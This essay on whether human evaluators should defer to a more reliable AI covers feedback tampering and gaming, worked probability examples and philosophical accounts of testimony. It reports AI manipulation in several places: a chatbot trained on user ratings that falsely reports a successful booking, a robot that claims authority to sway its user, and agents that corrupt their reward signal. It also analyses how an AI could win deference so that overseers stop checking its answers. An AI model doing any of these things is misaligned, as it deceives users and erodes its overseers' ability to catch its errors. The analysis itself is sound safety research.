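# Persuading an evaluator to defer to a more reliable AI

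## The problem: judging a system that is right more often than its judge

Developers of AI systems rely on human judgment both to train a system, using people's ratings of its outputs, and to decide whether to approve or correct its behaviour. Whoever gives these judgments is the evaluator, usually a person but sometimes another AI system. Relying on the evaluator makes sense when the evaluator knows better than the system, but less so on questions where the system is more reliable, meaning that it is right more often than the evaluator. Such questions become more common as AI systems improve.

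On questions where a system is right more often than its evaluator, it can make the evaluator's judgments more accurate just by getting the evaluator to trust it, without explaining anything. One can see this as legitimate persuasion, since the evaluator ends up with more true beliefs, or as tampering with the one judgment that should check the system. AI safety researchers have mostly studied it as tampering. Philosophers have argued for much longer about when a person may take someone else's word.

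### How ratings turn into rewards

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, describe the basic method, in which evaluators rate samples of a system's behaviour. A separate program, the reward model, learns from those ratings what evaluators like. The developers then use reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, to train the system to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. The method is attractive because evaluators can often recognise good work that they could not do themselves, but it does not by itself solve the problem of work that they cannot evaluate either.

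Some training directly uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ordinary users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that a company would want to do this because the data are free and satisfied users are good for business. In the version they studied, the developer collects conversations with the current model, sorts them by user rating, adjusts the model towards the liked ones and away from the disliked ones, and repeats.

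An evaluator's judgment can also determine what a system is allowed to do next, without any retraining. Kenton and colleagues consider a human gatekeeper who decides whether a text-only system may use the internet or control physical machinery.

The system can affect the evaluator's judgment as well as the work being judged. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a diagram with arrows from an agent's actions to whatever those actions change, and from there to its reward. The developers intend the agent to earn more reward by improving the state of the world, which the evaluator sees and scores more highly. But the agent's actions can also affect the feedback itself by changing how the evaluator judges. The reward model then learns from the changed judgments, so the reward goes up although the work is no better, and training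 for reward favours this path as well as the intended one.

One toy example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds, where the agent has to find out whether the user likes each. It can visit an expert, who reports the user's real tastes, or a fool, who is happy with anything. The reward model treats both as reliable, so the agent usually earns more reward by visiting the fool and then collecting all the rocks and diamonds.

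For a system that outputs only language, the two paths are hard to separate, because the same text can both answer the question and try to influence the evaluator's opinion of the answer. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *REALab* that a supervisor's feedback is safer from interference when the agent handles inanimate objects than when it must talk to the supervisor. They think the agent cannot influence the feedback in many current uses of reinforcement learning, but they expect feedback that it can influence to become the norm in important applications, particularly where humans have to supply it.

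Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system with an incentive to manipulate may never act on it, because it lacks the data, training or capacity. But Williams and colleagues did produce such behaviour in experiments with simulated users. In one set-up, a user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the failure. Users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it mentioned the error. After training, it often reported a successful booking instead, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

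### Feedback tampering and feedback gaming

Everitt and Hutter named this problem feedback tampering. In their 2019 wording, the agent manipulates the user into giving feedback that increases the agent's reward but not the user's utility. A 2021 revision by Everitt and co-authors defines it more generally as the agent influencing how its reward function is trained or updated, and uses "tampering" only for inappropriate influence. Applied to evaluators, both definitions center on an AI influencing them to give feedback that raises its reward but does not serve them.

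In one of the 2019 examples, which is very close to the subject here, a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds. Before asking its user which to fetch, it cites its own "infinite wisdom" and promises a luxurious afterlife to people who choose rocks. The user says rocks, and the reward model records a preference for them. The robot offered no argument about rocks, only a claim to authority, which in this case was false.

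The 2021 definition depends mostly on the word "inappropriate", which has to be judged against some standard. For the simpler case of an agent that can alter its reward function directly, Everitt and his co-authors have the designer state in advance the conditions under which the reward function is supposed to operate. In their grid, one of these conditions is that the agent does not walk around the user to avoid a correction. They concede that without such a statement, one cannot tell tampering from any other change in the environment.

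Kumar and colleagues also call tampering "tricky to define precisely, despite clear intuitions in specific cases". Their simulator avoids this difficulty by making feedback physical. The reward is stored as the distance between two blocks, so an agent that picks up a block changes the reward. The plain reward-seeking agent went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples it should have been gathering. The experimenters can measure the corruption by subtracting the value someone wrote from the value the agent read. This method doesn't work with a human evaluator, because there is no written value to subtract.

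Williams and colleagues use the term "feedback gaming", which is narrower because it involves harm. They call a user "gameable" if harmful means can get positive feedback from that user. The name can mislead, because earlier literature used "reward gaming" for exploiting a flaw in the reward without changing the process that produces it, and contrasted this with tampering. Feedback gaming includes manipulating and deceiving the people who give the feedback, so under that earlier distinction it is a form of tampering. A system that wins approval by getting people to believe its correct answers has not obviously gamed anyone, but whether it has tampered depends on what counts as appropriate influence.

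### Two marks of legitimate persuasion

Forbidding a system from influencing its evaluator at all would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues reject the rule that any significant change in a person is a harm, because people change anyway and many changes are good for them, as when a news service corrects someone's beliefs. Similarly, an evaluator who learns nothing from a better-informed system is not obviously safer.

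The usual distinction is between rational persuasion and manipulation. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) defines rational persuasion as openly engaging a person's reasoning with arguments and evidence, and manipulation as covertly exploiting that reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. These definitions fit a debate well but a request for trust poorly, because such a request can be open and still ask the person not to scrutinise the answer.

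Two other proposed tests depend on the judgments the evaluator ends up with. Under the accuracy test, influence is legitimate if it makes the evaluator's judgments more accurate. Under the informed-judgment test, it is legitimate if it moves evaluators towards the judgments they would make if well informed.

Both have precedents in the tampering literature. The 2021 revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper describes an agent that must infer its reward function from what the user does and says, rather than receiving it directly. Under certain assumptions, such an agent has reason to influence the user's data only to make it more informative about what the user wants. This is close to the accuracy test, although the revision also warns that the agent might interrogate its user by force to get information. Kenton and colleagues borrow a similar idea from the study of animal signals. A signal is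 reliable if it consistently accompanies some fact and the receiver benefits from knowing that fact. On one reading, this means the receiver does better on average by heeding the signal than by ignoring it.

The informed-judgment test comes from attempts to define what a person would have wanted without the interference. One design in the same 2021 revision scores an agent by the feedback it would have received had it followed a fixed, harmless policy, as a guide to what "a non-manipulated user wants". Kumar and colleagues define the true reward for a personal assistant by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation, and count the gap between those and the reported preferences as corruption. When a question has a right answer, the test doesn't specify whether "well informed" means knowing the facts that settle the question or knowing how reliable the AI is. An evaluator who knew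 only how reliable the AI is could reasonably judge as the AI does without understanding why.

Kenton and colleagues count white lies as deception. They also class influence as manipulative if it benefits the agent and bypasses the person's rational deliberation, even if the person gains. They include these cases because they would rather know about all such behaviour and then decide what to do about it. Influence that meets this definition of manipulation could pass either of the tests above.

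### Taking someone's word and following an argument

Reliability, trust, deference and being convinced by an argument are easy to confuse. Reliability is how often a source is right on a given kind of question. Trust is the evaluator's estimate of that reliability, together with a readiness to rely on the source, and it can be too high or too low. Deference is adopting the source's verdict because the source gave it, without judging the reasons for it. An evaluator who finds an argument convincing has not deferred, even if the argument came from the AI and the evaluator would never have thought of it.

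Philosophers already have names for this last contrast. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, separates direct influence, where I adopt your opinion because it is yours, from indirect influence, where you show me evidence and I make up my own mind. He traces the distinction to Allan Gibbard (1990), who called the two "authority" and "Socratic influence", and Richard Foley (2001), who called them "authority" and "influence". Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes the contrast from the speaker's side. I can give you a reason to believe me by affecting the evidence you have, or I can invite your trust. Inviting trust is testimony, in which a source offers its say-so as a reason to believe what it says.

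*Self-Trust and the Authority of Others* (Foley, 2001) also separates the question of whether a speaker is sincere from the question of how much their opinion should count if they are. The same distinction applies to an AI. A system could be right 90% of the time when it reports its best answer and still sometimes report something else because evaluators prefer it. The booking chatbot had the information it needed to tell whether the booking had gone through.

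Persuasion by argument is not necessarily safer than persuasion by authority. Kenton and colleagues warn that any system with an incentive to be convincing may deceive, because a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth. They are still hopeful that what people find convincing will track the truth fairly well.

The two kinds of influence can also combine. An AI could show an evaluator its record on a thousand past questions, all checked by someone else, and the evaluator could study the record and conclude that the AI is reliable. The AI would then have used Socratic influence on the question of whom to trust. If the evaluator accepts the AI's next answer without checking it, the AI is influencing that answer's acceptance through authority. The evaluator can have good reasons to defer, but those reasons concern the AI's reliability rather than the content of the answer.

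### An evaluator who is right 70% of the time

Suppose an AI answers yes/no questions, and the true answer is yes for half of them. An evaluator working alone gets 70% right. The AI gets 90% right. Each does equally well whether the true answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent once the truth is fixed, so that a mistake by the evaluator on some question gives no hint about whether the AI got it wrong too. (Real people and real systems surely share some mistakes. The assumption keeps the arithmetic clean.) Both are right on 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of questions, and the other cases follow in the same way. Out of 100 questions, on average:

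| | Evaluator right | Evaluator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63 | 27 |
| AI wrong | 7 | 3 |

With only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is 66 questions out of 100.

If the evaluator approves an answer when it matches the evaluator's own verdict, and approval is the AI's reward, the AI earns approval 66 times. Of the 34 answers that the evaluator rejects, 27 are correct, so most of the AI's penalties are for correct answers. Another 3 approvals go to answers that both of them got wrong. The evaluator's errors make this a poor training signal.

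Then the AI adds a sentence to its answers, "Trust me, I am right nine times out of ten." The claim is true, and the evaluator believes it and from then on adopts the AI's verdict on every question. The evaluator's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. Approvals rise from 66 to 100, though the AI's answers are still 90 right and 10 wrong.

This has one of the two features of feedback tampering, because the AI's words have raised its own reward by half without improving any of its answers. The other feature seems to be missing, because the evaluator wanted correct verdicts and now has more of them. The AI didn't lie or hide anything. Under the accuracy test, the influence is legitimate by a wide margin. But the evaluator has stopped judging the AI's answers, which was its job, and now passes all of them, including the 7 errors it would have caught on its own.

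## When deferring to the AI gives the most accurate judgments

The main argument for deferring to a more reliable source is based on counting mistakes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz first made it about political authority, and Linda Zagzebski later applied it to belief, where philosophers call it the track-record argument. Suppose a person knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than they do on some range of questions. The person could think through each question alone, then give extra weight to the authority's answer whenever the two disagree. They would be wrong only as often as the authority in the disagreements where they adopt its answer, but as often as before in the rest. So they will make the fewest mistakes by adopting the authority's answer every time.

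In the example where the evaluator is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, they disagree on 34 of 100 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those, or 79%. An evaluator who never defers gets 70 questions right, one who defers on a random half of the disagreements gets 80, and one who always defers gets 90. Deferring on a disagreement adds about 0.6 of a correct answer on average, so the evaluator's judgments are most accurate when they defer on every one.

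An evaluator can do better than always deferring if it knows which questions it answers more reliably than the AI. Suppose the evaluator averages 70% on 100 questions, but is right 95% of the time on 20 of them, perhaps because they concern its own trade, and only about 64% of the time on the other 80. If it knows which 20 they are, it should keep its own verdicts there and follow the AI on the rest, which gets 91 right. The track-record argument doesn't apply to those 20 questions, because the AI isn't the more reliable of the two on them. An evaluator that could pick out the AI's mistakes in general would be better than the AI at answering the questions, contrary to what we supposed. Feeling sure helps only if the evaluator is more likely to be right when it feels sure.

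Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he proposed a principle of epistemic deference, under which we should defer to such a system whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours ("probably, on most topics"). The questions he had in mind included what goals to give the system, on which he thought our own understanding was probably deeply flawed. *Principle of epistemic deference*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, classes the principle as a heuristic. That seems right, because an evaluator has to judge one particular answer, and its topic may be an exception. The principle also concerns the system's beliefs, and an evaluator sees only its reports, which may differ from them.

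### Why the evaluator's own view still helps

On yes/no verdicts, the evaluator in the example can do no better than copy the AI. But if it still forms its own view, it can judge more accurately how confident to be in each answer. The AI is right on 63 of the 66 answers where the two agree, so the evaluator can be 95% confident in those. When they disagree, it can be 79% confident in the AI's answer. An evaluator who copies every answer and holds each with 90% confidence ignores this difference.

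Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, derives the general formula. Suppose a claim starts out at even odds, one source is *y* confident in it and another is *z* confident, and their evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. Someone who hears both should have confidence

*yz* / (*yz* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *z*)).

If the AI is right with probability 0.9 and the evaluator agrees with its answer, giving it a probability of 0.7, the formula gives 0.63/0.66, or 95%. If the evaluator disagrees, giving the AI's answer only 0.3, the formula gives 0.27/0.34, or 79%.

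The result for agreement can look odd, since 95% is higher than either source's own confidence. Weatherson explains it with an example. An urn holds 50 marbles, half of them white, and one has an invisible mark. Two experts estimate the probability that the marked marble is white. The first sees a jar containing the marked marble and nine others drawn at random, counts seven white out of ten, and reports 70%. The experimenter then replaces the nine unmarked marbles with a new random draw, and the second expert also counts seven white and reports 70%. A person who hears both reports should be 84% confident that the marked marble is white, because two separate samples both support its being white.

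If the second expert had looked at the same ten marbles, the second report would add nothing and the answer would stay at 70%. Between these extremes, Weatherson found that confidence rises in nearly equal steps as the experimenter swaps more marbles. When the experts share about half their evidence, his rule of thumb gives roughly 77%. An evaluator who has learned from the same textbooks as the AI, or from the AI itself, should therefore gain less confidence from agreeing with it.

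One common way to score confidence is by squared error. The score is the square of the distance between the confidence and the truth, counting a true answer as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. An evaluator who is 90% confident scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. If the answers are right 90% of the time, the average is 0.09. The other policies in the example work out as follows:

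| What the evaluator does | Confidence in the AI's answer if they agree | If they disagree | Right verdicts out of 100 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 70% | 30% | 70 | 0.210 |
| Averages the two confidences | 80% | 60% | 90 | 0.113 |
| Copies the AI | 90% | 90% | 90 | 0.090 |
| Combines the two by the formula | 95% | 79% | 90 | 0.084 |

Copying the AI gets about 95% of the available improvement. Also using the evaluator's own view, if done properly, reduces the error from 0.090 to 0.084, a real but small gain. Splitting the difference between the two views is less accurate here than copying the AI, even though it feels fair and modest.

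### When the AI has already used what the evaluator knows

Even the small gain depends on the AI not having already used the evaluator's view. Suppose the AI's evidence included the evaluator's verdict, and the AI reports its confidence as well as its answer. It will give the same answers as before, because the rest of its evidence outweighs that verdict, but it will now report 95% confidence on the 66 questions where the evaluator agrees with it and 79% on the other 34. An evaluator who copies these numbers gets the full 0.084 without adjusting them.

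Trying to improve on the AI's probabilities makes them less accurate. If the evaluator forgets that the AI has already taken the evaluator's view into account and applies the formula again, 95% becomes 98% and 79% becomes 62%. The average squared error rises to 0.095, which is worse than if the evaluator had no view and gave every answer 90%.

Philosophers call this "screening off". Once you know the AI's opinion, the evaluator's evidence gives you no further information about the correct answer. This differs from the independence assumed above, which meant that once you know the correct answer, the evaluator's verdict gives you no further information about the AI's verdict.

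Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, argues that many views in epistemology rely on the principle that judgments screen off the evidence behind them, and that this principle is false. The example gives one reason to be careful with it. If the AI has used everything the evaluator knows but reports only "yes" or "no", it gives the same answer whether it is 95% or 79% confident. The evaluator can still use their own view to tell these cases apart. So the AI needs to have seen the evaluator's evidence and to report its resulting confidence, which has to be accurate.

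When the evaluator knows something the AI doesn't, the AI's answer doesn't account for that information, so the evaluator can do better than copying it. The most direct method is to tell the AI and ask again. Guessing how the AI would have responded is riskier, because a fact that seems to count against an answer may fit it when combined with the rest of the evidence. It is also disputed whether an evaluator who defers should stop treating their own reasons as reasons at all, or only give them no extra weight in the calculation.

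### Handing over every decision

An evaluator also has to decide whether to approve an answer, reject it, pay for a check, or ask someone else. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of deference on such decisions. On this account, you defer to a source if, for any decision, you would rather let it choose for you, using its own opinions and your goals, than choose yourself.

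A simpler account, on which deferring to a source means adopting its confidence in every claim, fails when the source doubts its own expertise. Suppose you defer to whichever of two models is the better judge, and the better one is only 80% sure that it is the better one. On the supposition that this model is the better judge, you must be certain that it is, but copying all of its opinions would make you only 80% sure.

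Dorst and colleagues replace copying with a condition they call total trust. You totally trust a source if, whenever you learn that it expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, you also expect *X* to be at least *t*. In symbols, for every *X* and every *t*,

E<sub>π</sub>(*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*,

where E<sub>π</sub> is your expectation and E is the source's. *X* can be anything with a numerical value that you are unsure of, such as the number of bugs in a program or the money you would lose by approving it. A yes/no claim is the special case where *X* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and expecting *X* then just means giving the claim a probability.

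They prove, for a finite number of possibilities, that you totally trust a source if and only if you would let it make every decision for you. To see why total trust is necessary, suppose it fails because you would expect *X* to be only 8 when the AI expects it to be at least 10. If you are offered a choice between *X* and a fixed payment just under 10, the AI will take *X* whenever its estimate reaches 10, and in those cases you expect to get only 8. You would do better to take the payment every time, so you would not let the AI make this decision. The rest of the proof shows that any decision you would rather make yourself must come from a failure of this kind.

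*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of total trust. A person thinks two possible states, *a* and *b*, are equally likely. If *a* is true, the AI is 80% confident of *a*. If *b* is true, it is 90% confident of *b*. One bet wins 1 in *a* and loses 1 in *b*, and the other does the reverse. To the person, both bets are worth 0 on average. In state *a*, the AI values the first bet at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it takes that bet and wins. In state *b*, it values the second at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and wins again. Delegating is therefore worth 1, while choosing alone is worth 0. For any other decision about *a* and *b*, delegating is at least as good as choosing alone, because the AI's confidence is closer to the truth than the person's in both states.

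The person in this example totally trusts the AI without copying its estimate. The AI is 80% confident of *a* only when *a* is true, so a person who learns that the AI is 80% confident should become certain of *a*. This is consistent with total trust, which requires only that the person's estimate be at least as high as the AI's.

The condition also rules out sources that are systematically wrong. Dorst and colleagues consider a source that always gives the true state a probability of 20% and the false one 80%. An established alternative to copying a source's opinions is to adopt the opinions it would hold if it learned that it was the expert, and that rule would let you defer even to this source. Total trust rightly fails here because the source picks the losing bet every time.

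Trusting a source on each claim separately is also not enough, because a person can do so and still have good reason not to let the source place a bet for them. Dorst and colleagues construct a gamble with three possible results: winning 29, losing 3 or losing 13. The person gives these probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and so expects to lose 0.26. The source might hold any of three opinions, and the gamble looks worth taking on all three. Yet the person trusts the source on every yes/no claim about the outcome. If they learned that the source's confidence in a claim was at least a certain level, their own confidence would be at least that level too. This remains true when both of them first assume some other claim.

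The theorem about decisions has a counterpart about accuracy. Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust a source exactly when you expect its estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy, provided that the measures cover estimates of quantities as well as probabilities of claims. The full accuracy case for deference is therefore equivalent to the case for handing over decisions. But it requires much more than a track record, because an AI getting 90 answers right where its evaluator gets 70 is only one comparison on one measure.

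Most trust is also limited to a subject. Dorst and colleagues note that one might let a weather forecaster make any decision that depends on tomorrow's weather, but no decision about old bananas. An evaluator could likewise trust an AI totally on arithmetic but ignore its opinion on whether the project is worth doing.

### When the AI's values differ

All of this assumed that the AI would choose by the evaluator's goals. Herrmann and colleagues drop that assumption and ask again when a person should delegate *every* decision. They conclude that the person's values and the AI's must be almost perfectly aligned. For every pair of options, the AI must prefer whichever one the person would prefer after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants. If they would still rank some pair differently, and the range of options is rich enough, then some decision depends on just that difference, and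 the person should make that decision themselves. The result assumes that both parties maximise expected utility and that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values. Real systems are messier, which Herrmann and colleagues expect to make the problem harder.

Delegating one kind of decision is far less demanding. People can get a good bargain by letting a financial adviser manage their savings, even if they would rather not pay the fees. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box worth −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it and get nothing. On her own she always opens it, and makes 2 on average. Bob knows one of the two values that are not in the box. But his payoff from opening it is either 4 more than Alice's or 3 less, and she can't tell which.

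If Bob shared Alice's values exactly, his extra knowledge would raise her average to 2.33. With the bias, it falls to 1.92, slightly less than she would get by deciding for herself, so she should not defer to him. If the bias is only half a unit in either direction, Bob still wants something different from Alice, but the difference is never enough to change what he does with a box, and she gets the full 2.33. In that case she should let him choose, though it would be unwise to let him make all her decisions.

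An evaluator therefore has to consider which questions the AI's goals would lead it to answer differently. An AI trained for approval may have nothing to gain from a wrong answer about the boiling point of ethanol, but when it judges whether its own work deserves approval, its reward and the evaluator's interest can differ as much as on any question. An evaluator who defers on everything relies on the AI for both kinds of question, and an excellent record where the AI has nothing to gain from a wrong answer is poor evidence of how it will judge its own work.

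### What yes/no accuracy leaves out

In the running example, the evaluator should follow the AI in any disagreement as long as it trusts the AI more than itself. Whether it thinks the AI is right 71%, 90% or 99.9% of the time, it reaches the same verdicts, and 90 out of 100 are correct. If the accuracy test measures only verdicts, all three levels of trust get the same score, so an AI that is right nine times in ten could pass even if it convinced its evaluator that it is right 999 times in 1,000.

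Two people who give the same verdict can still make different decisions, depending on the stakes. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, a person hears a rain forecast of either 60% or 40% from a forecaster they think is far too cautious. The person takes a forecast of 60% to mean that it will certainly rain. After that forecast, both the person and the forecaster would say that it will rain, but only the person would buy a ticket that costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if it does.

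Evaluators face the same kind of choice when they decide whether to check an answer. Suppose a check carries a loss of 1 and always reveals the truth, while an uncaught error carries a loss of 20. An evaluator who thinks the AI is 90% likely to be right expects a loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 from an unchecked answer, so it should check. At 99%, the expected loss falls to 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so it should not. At 95%, checking and not checking have the same expected loss.

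If the AI is actually right 90% of the time, checking all 100 answers gives a total loss of 100, while checking none lets 10 errors through and gives a loss of 200. Raising the evaluator's trust from 90% to 99% therefore doesn't change its initial verdicts, but it doubles the loss because the evaluator stops checking.

An evaluator who still forms its own view can do slightly better than either. If it correctly trusts the AI at 90%, it is 95.5% confident when its view and the AI's agree, which is just enough to skip the check. It checks only the 34 disagreements and misses the 3 cases where both are wrong, for a total loss of 94 (34 from the checks and 60 from the errors).

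| Trust in an AI that is right 90% of the time | Right verdicts before any check | Average squared error if the evaluator has no view of its own | Cost without its own view | Cost using its own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 90 | 0.126 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.090 | 100 | 94 |
| 99% | 90 | 0.098 | 200 | 200 |
| 99.9% | 90 | 0.100 | 200 | 200 |

Scoring confidence instead of verdicts only partly solves the problem. Squared error favours the correct trust of 90%, but it ranks trust of 99% well ahead of trust of 71%, even though the over-trusting evaluator's losses are twice as large in this example. Squared error weighs overconfidence and underconfidence in a fixed way, which need not match how much each matters in a particular job. If checks took a lot of effort and errors did little harm, too little trust would be the worse mistake. Dorst and colleagues therefore have to require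 better accuracy on every reasonable measure before they can conclude that someone should hand over every decision.

The same goes for an AI that is overconfident about itself. Suppose it gets 90% of its answers right but is 99% sure of each one. Its verdicts are still far better than the evaluator's. But if the evaluator lets it decide which answers need checking, it will decide that none do, resulting in a loss of 200 when the evaluator could have kept the loss to 94. The AI also fails total trust, because an evaluator who knows its record and learns that it is at least 99% sure should still expect it to be right only 90% of the time. The evaluator should use the AI's answers but decide for itself which ones to check.

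Over-trust also keeps evaluators from acting on their own doubts. With these costs, once trust passes about 98%, a check no longer seems worthwhile even when the evaluator disagrees with the AI.

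## What entitles someone to take a source's word, and whether an AI can give it

The calculations so far assumed that the evaluator knows the AI is right 90% of the time. A real evaluator would have to learn this somehow, and accepting the figure from the AI would already mean taking its word. Philosophers have three main accounts of what entitles a person to believe something because someone said it, and each implies something about how a source may properly win trust.

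### Evidence that the speaker is reliable

David Hume thought that we are right to believe witnesses because experience shows that reports usually match the facts. This view, called reductionism, treats believing someone as an ordinary inference from evidence, like expecting rain when the barometer falls. But nobody has checked enough reports to establish this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes C. A. J. Coady (1992), who pointed out how little of our knowledge comes from what we have seen ourselves. Few people have established that the lights in the sky are very far away. If we learned most of the facts from other people's reports, we can't use those facts to show that reports are generally true.

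Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that nobody could confirm the reliability of testimony as a whole in this way, partly because children have to simply trust adults in order to learn a language. But she thinks a hearer only needs independent evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement, and can use things learned from other people to find it.

As a first approximation, Fricker calls a speaker trustworthy about a claim if, were they to assert it, it would be true. She rejects a weaker definition, which requires only that the speaker doesn't assert the claim or that the claim is true. A hearer who already knew the claim would know that this condition was met without knowing anything about the speaker. Likewise, an evaluator who trusts an AI's answer only because it matches what they already believed gains no support from the AI. Many independently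 confirmed answers, however, do build a track record.

The evaluator in the running example would struggle to build that record alone. If they mark the AI's answers against their own verdicts, the AI scores 66 out of 100, which makes it look worse than the evaluator. They can correct for this if they know that they are right 70% of the time and that the errors are independent. When the AI is right with probability *a*, the two agree with probability

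0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.4*a*,

which equals 0.66 only if *a* is 0.9.

But a few extra shared mistakes can make this correction wrong. An AI that is right only 80% of the time would also agree with the evaluator on 66 questions if they made 8 mistakes in common, instead of the 6 that independence predicts. The evaluator would then estimate its accuracy at 90%. A sound record needs questions whose answers someone has established without relying on the AI or the evaluator.

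For a reductionist, an AI properly wins trust by giving the evaluator evidence they can assess without already trusting the AI. If the AI says it is right nine times out of ten, the evaluator still has to check that claim independently.

Reductionists also want hearers to monitor speakers for signs that they are untrustworthy. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) argues from research on lie detection that people who do this form beliefs no more reliably than people who trust blindly. That is a good reason not to judge an AI by how honest it sounds, but it doesn't count against looking at its past answers.

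Evidence about a speaker can justify a belief even if the hearer has no evidence about the subject. John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, noticed that he believed many things without evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) recounts that Hardwig could imagine collecting evidence for some of these beliefs, but the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect too limited, to collect it for all of them. Hardwig concluded that if I have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, then I have good reason to believe it, even if I could never follow the expert's reasons. Insisting on thinking for myself could then be less rational than deferring to the expert.

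An evaluator faced with a proof too long to follow is in much the same position. But Hardwig's argument depends on the expert having good reasons, and a track record shows only that the AI is usually right.

### Trust unless there is reason for doubt

Suppose a stranger tells you that she grew up in Spokane, and you have no evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, uses this case to introduce the rival view, anti-reductionism, which holds that you may believe her. Its defenders include Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and, more recently, Coady and Tyler Burge. Under Burge's version, the Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept what someone presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason not to. Such a reason, called a defeater, removes or weakens the justification for relying on a source.

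On the anti-reductionist view, "someone told me" is already a complete justification, a position Fricker calls a charter for the gullible. This entitlement doesn't rest on a belief that most people tell the truth. As Fricker notes, a hearer who had to cite that belief would be back to inferring from evidence.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge argues that speech indicates thought, thought indicates a rational source, and one can rely on rational sources to present the truth. This argument is harder to apply to a language model, because philosophers disagree about whether there is any thought behind the meaningful sentences it produces. Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but denies that Burge has derived it from the nature of reason. If the principle instead depends on how human societies happen to work, it may not extend to machines.

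Burge also requires that believing what one hears be reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which people acquired the ability to understand speech. A hearer who has moved among habitual liars, and has seen no sign that they lie, is still entitled to believe them, though most of the resulting beliefs will be false. By the same reasoning, someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person could be entitled to believe it. But an evaluator knows they are dealing with an AI, and if they also know that its developers trained it to win approval, they have a reason to doubt it that they don't have with the stranger from Spokane.

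On this account, "trust me" adds nothing to a plain answer, because the evaluator could already accept that answer by default. A source can, however, properly remove a mistaken doubt. If an evaluator distrusts an AI's arithmetic because a colleague saw an older model fail, the AI could point out that the colleague tested a different model. Talking the evaluator out of a well-founded doubt would be improper, even if the AI's answer were right. If the doubt is about the AI's honesty, the AI's word alone will not be enough to show that the doubt is mistaken.

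Whether it is safer to trust by default or to demand evidence depends on the community one belongs to. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, compares simplified versions of these rules in a model where each scientist studies one pill. Scientists who study the same pill can share their data, but the rest can only ask each other whether a pill works. He finds that miscommunication, together with who talks to whom, can strongly affect how reliable each rule is. So an evaluator's habit of trusting colleagues may have served them well but still be a poor guide to trusting an AI.

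### Giving one's word

Both of these accounts treat what the speaker said as something that may or may not be reliable. Richard Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, thinks this leaves out the difference between believing a statement and believing the person who makes it. He thinks that when I tell you something, I freely take responsibility for its truth, and this gives you a reason to believe it that is different in kind from evidence. A photograph of two people together is evidence that they met, whatever the photographer intended, but a sketch of the same scene gives you a reason to believe they met only if the artist means to tell you that they did.

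This is the assurance view. It includes Hinchman's account of telling as an invitation to trust, because he thinks the hearer gets a reason to believe the claim just from understanding that the speaker is inviting trust. The speaker also takes on obligations. If the claim is false, the hearer can complain, and if someone else challenges it, the hearer can refer them back to the speaker.

Putriningrum objects in *The Importance of Sincerity* that a speaker's assurance is only weak support by itself, even if Moran is right about what sort of reason it is. Liars also give assurances, and so do sincere speakers who are incompetent in the subject. Accepting responsibility for a mistake doesn't make the mistake less likely, except perhaps by making the speaker more careful.

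*Understanding that We’re Getting Told*, a reply to Moran, adds that hearers need evidence to recognise that someone is assuming responsibility. This is usually obvious with a friend, but it is the main difficulty with an AI, because "trust me" has the form of an assurance whether or not anyone can be held to it. On the assurance view, a speaker can win trust by giving their word only if they can answer for it.

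### Whether an AI's answer is testimony

Philosophers devised these accounts for human speakers. Bell (2026) writes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most views of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate, and that present AI systems probably have no such intentions. If that is right, reading an AI's answer is more like reading a thermometer than taking a person's word.

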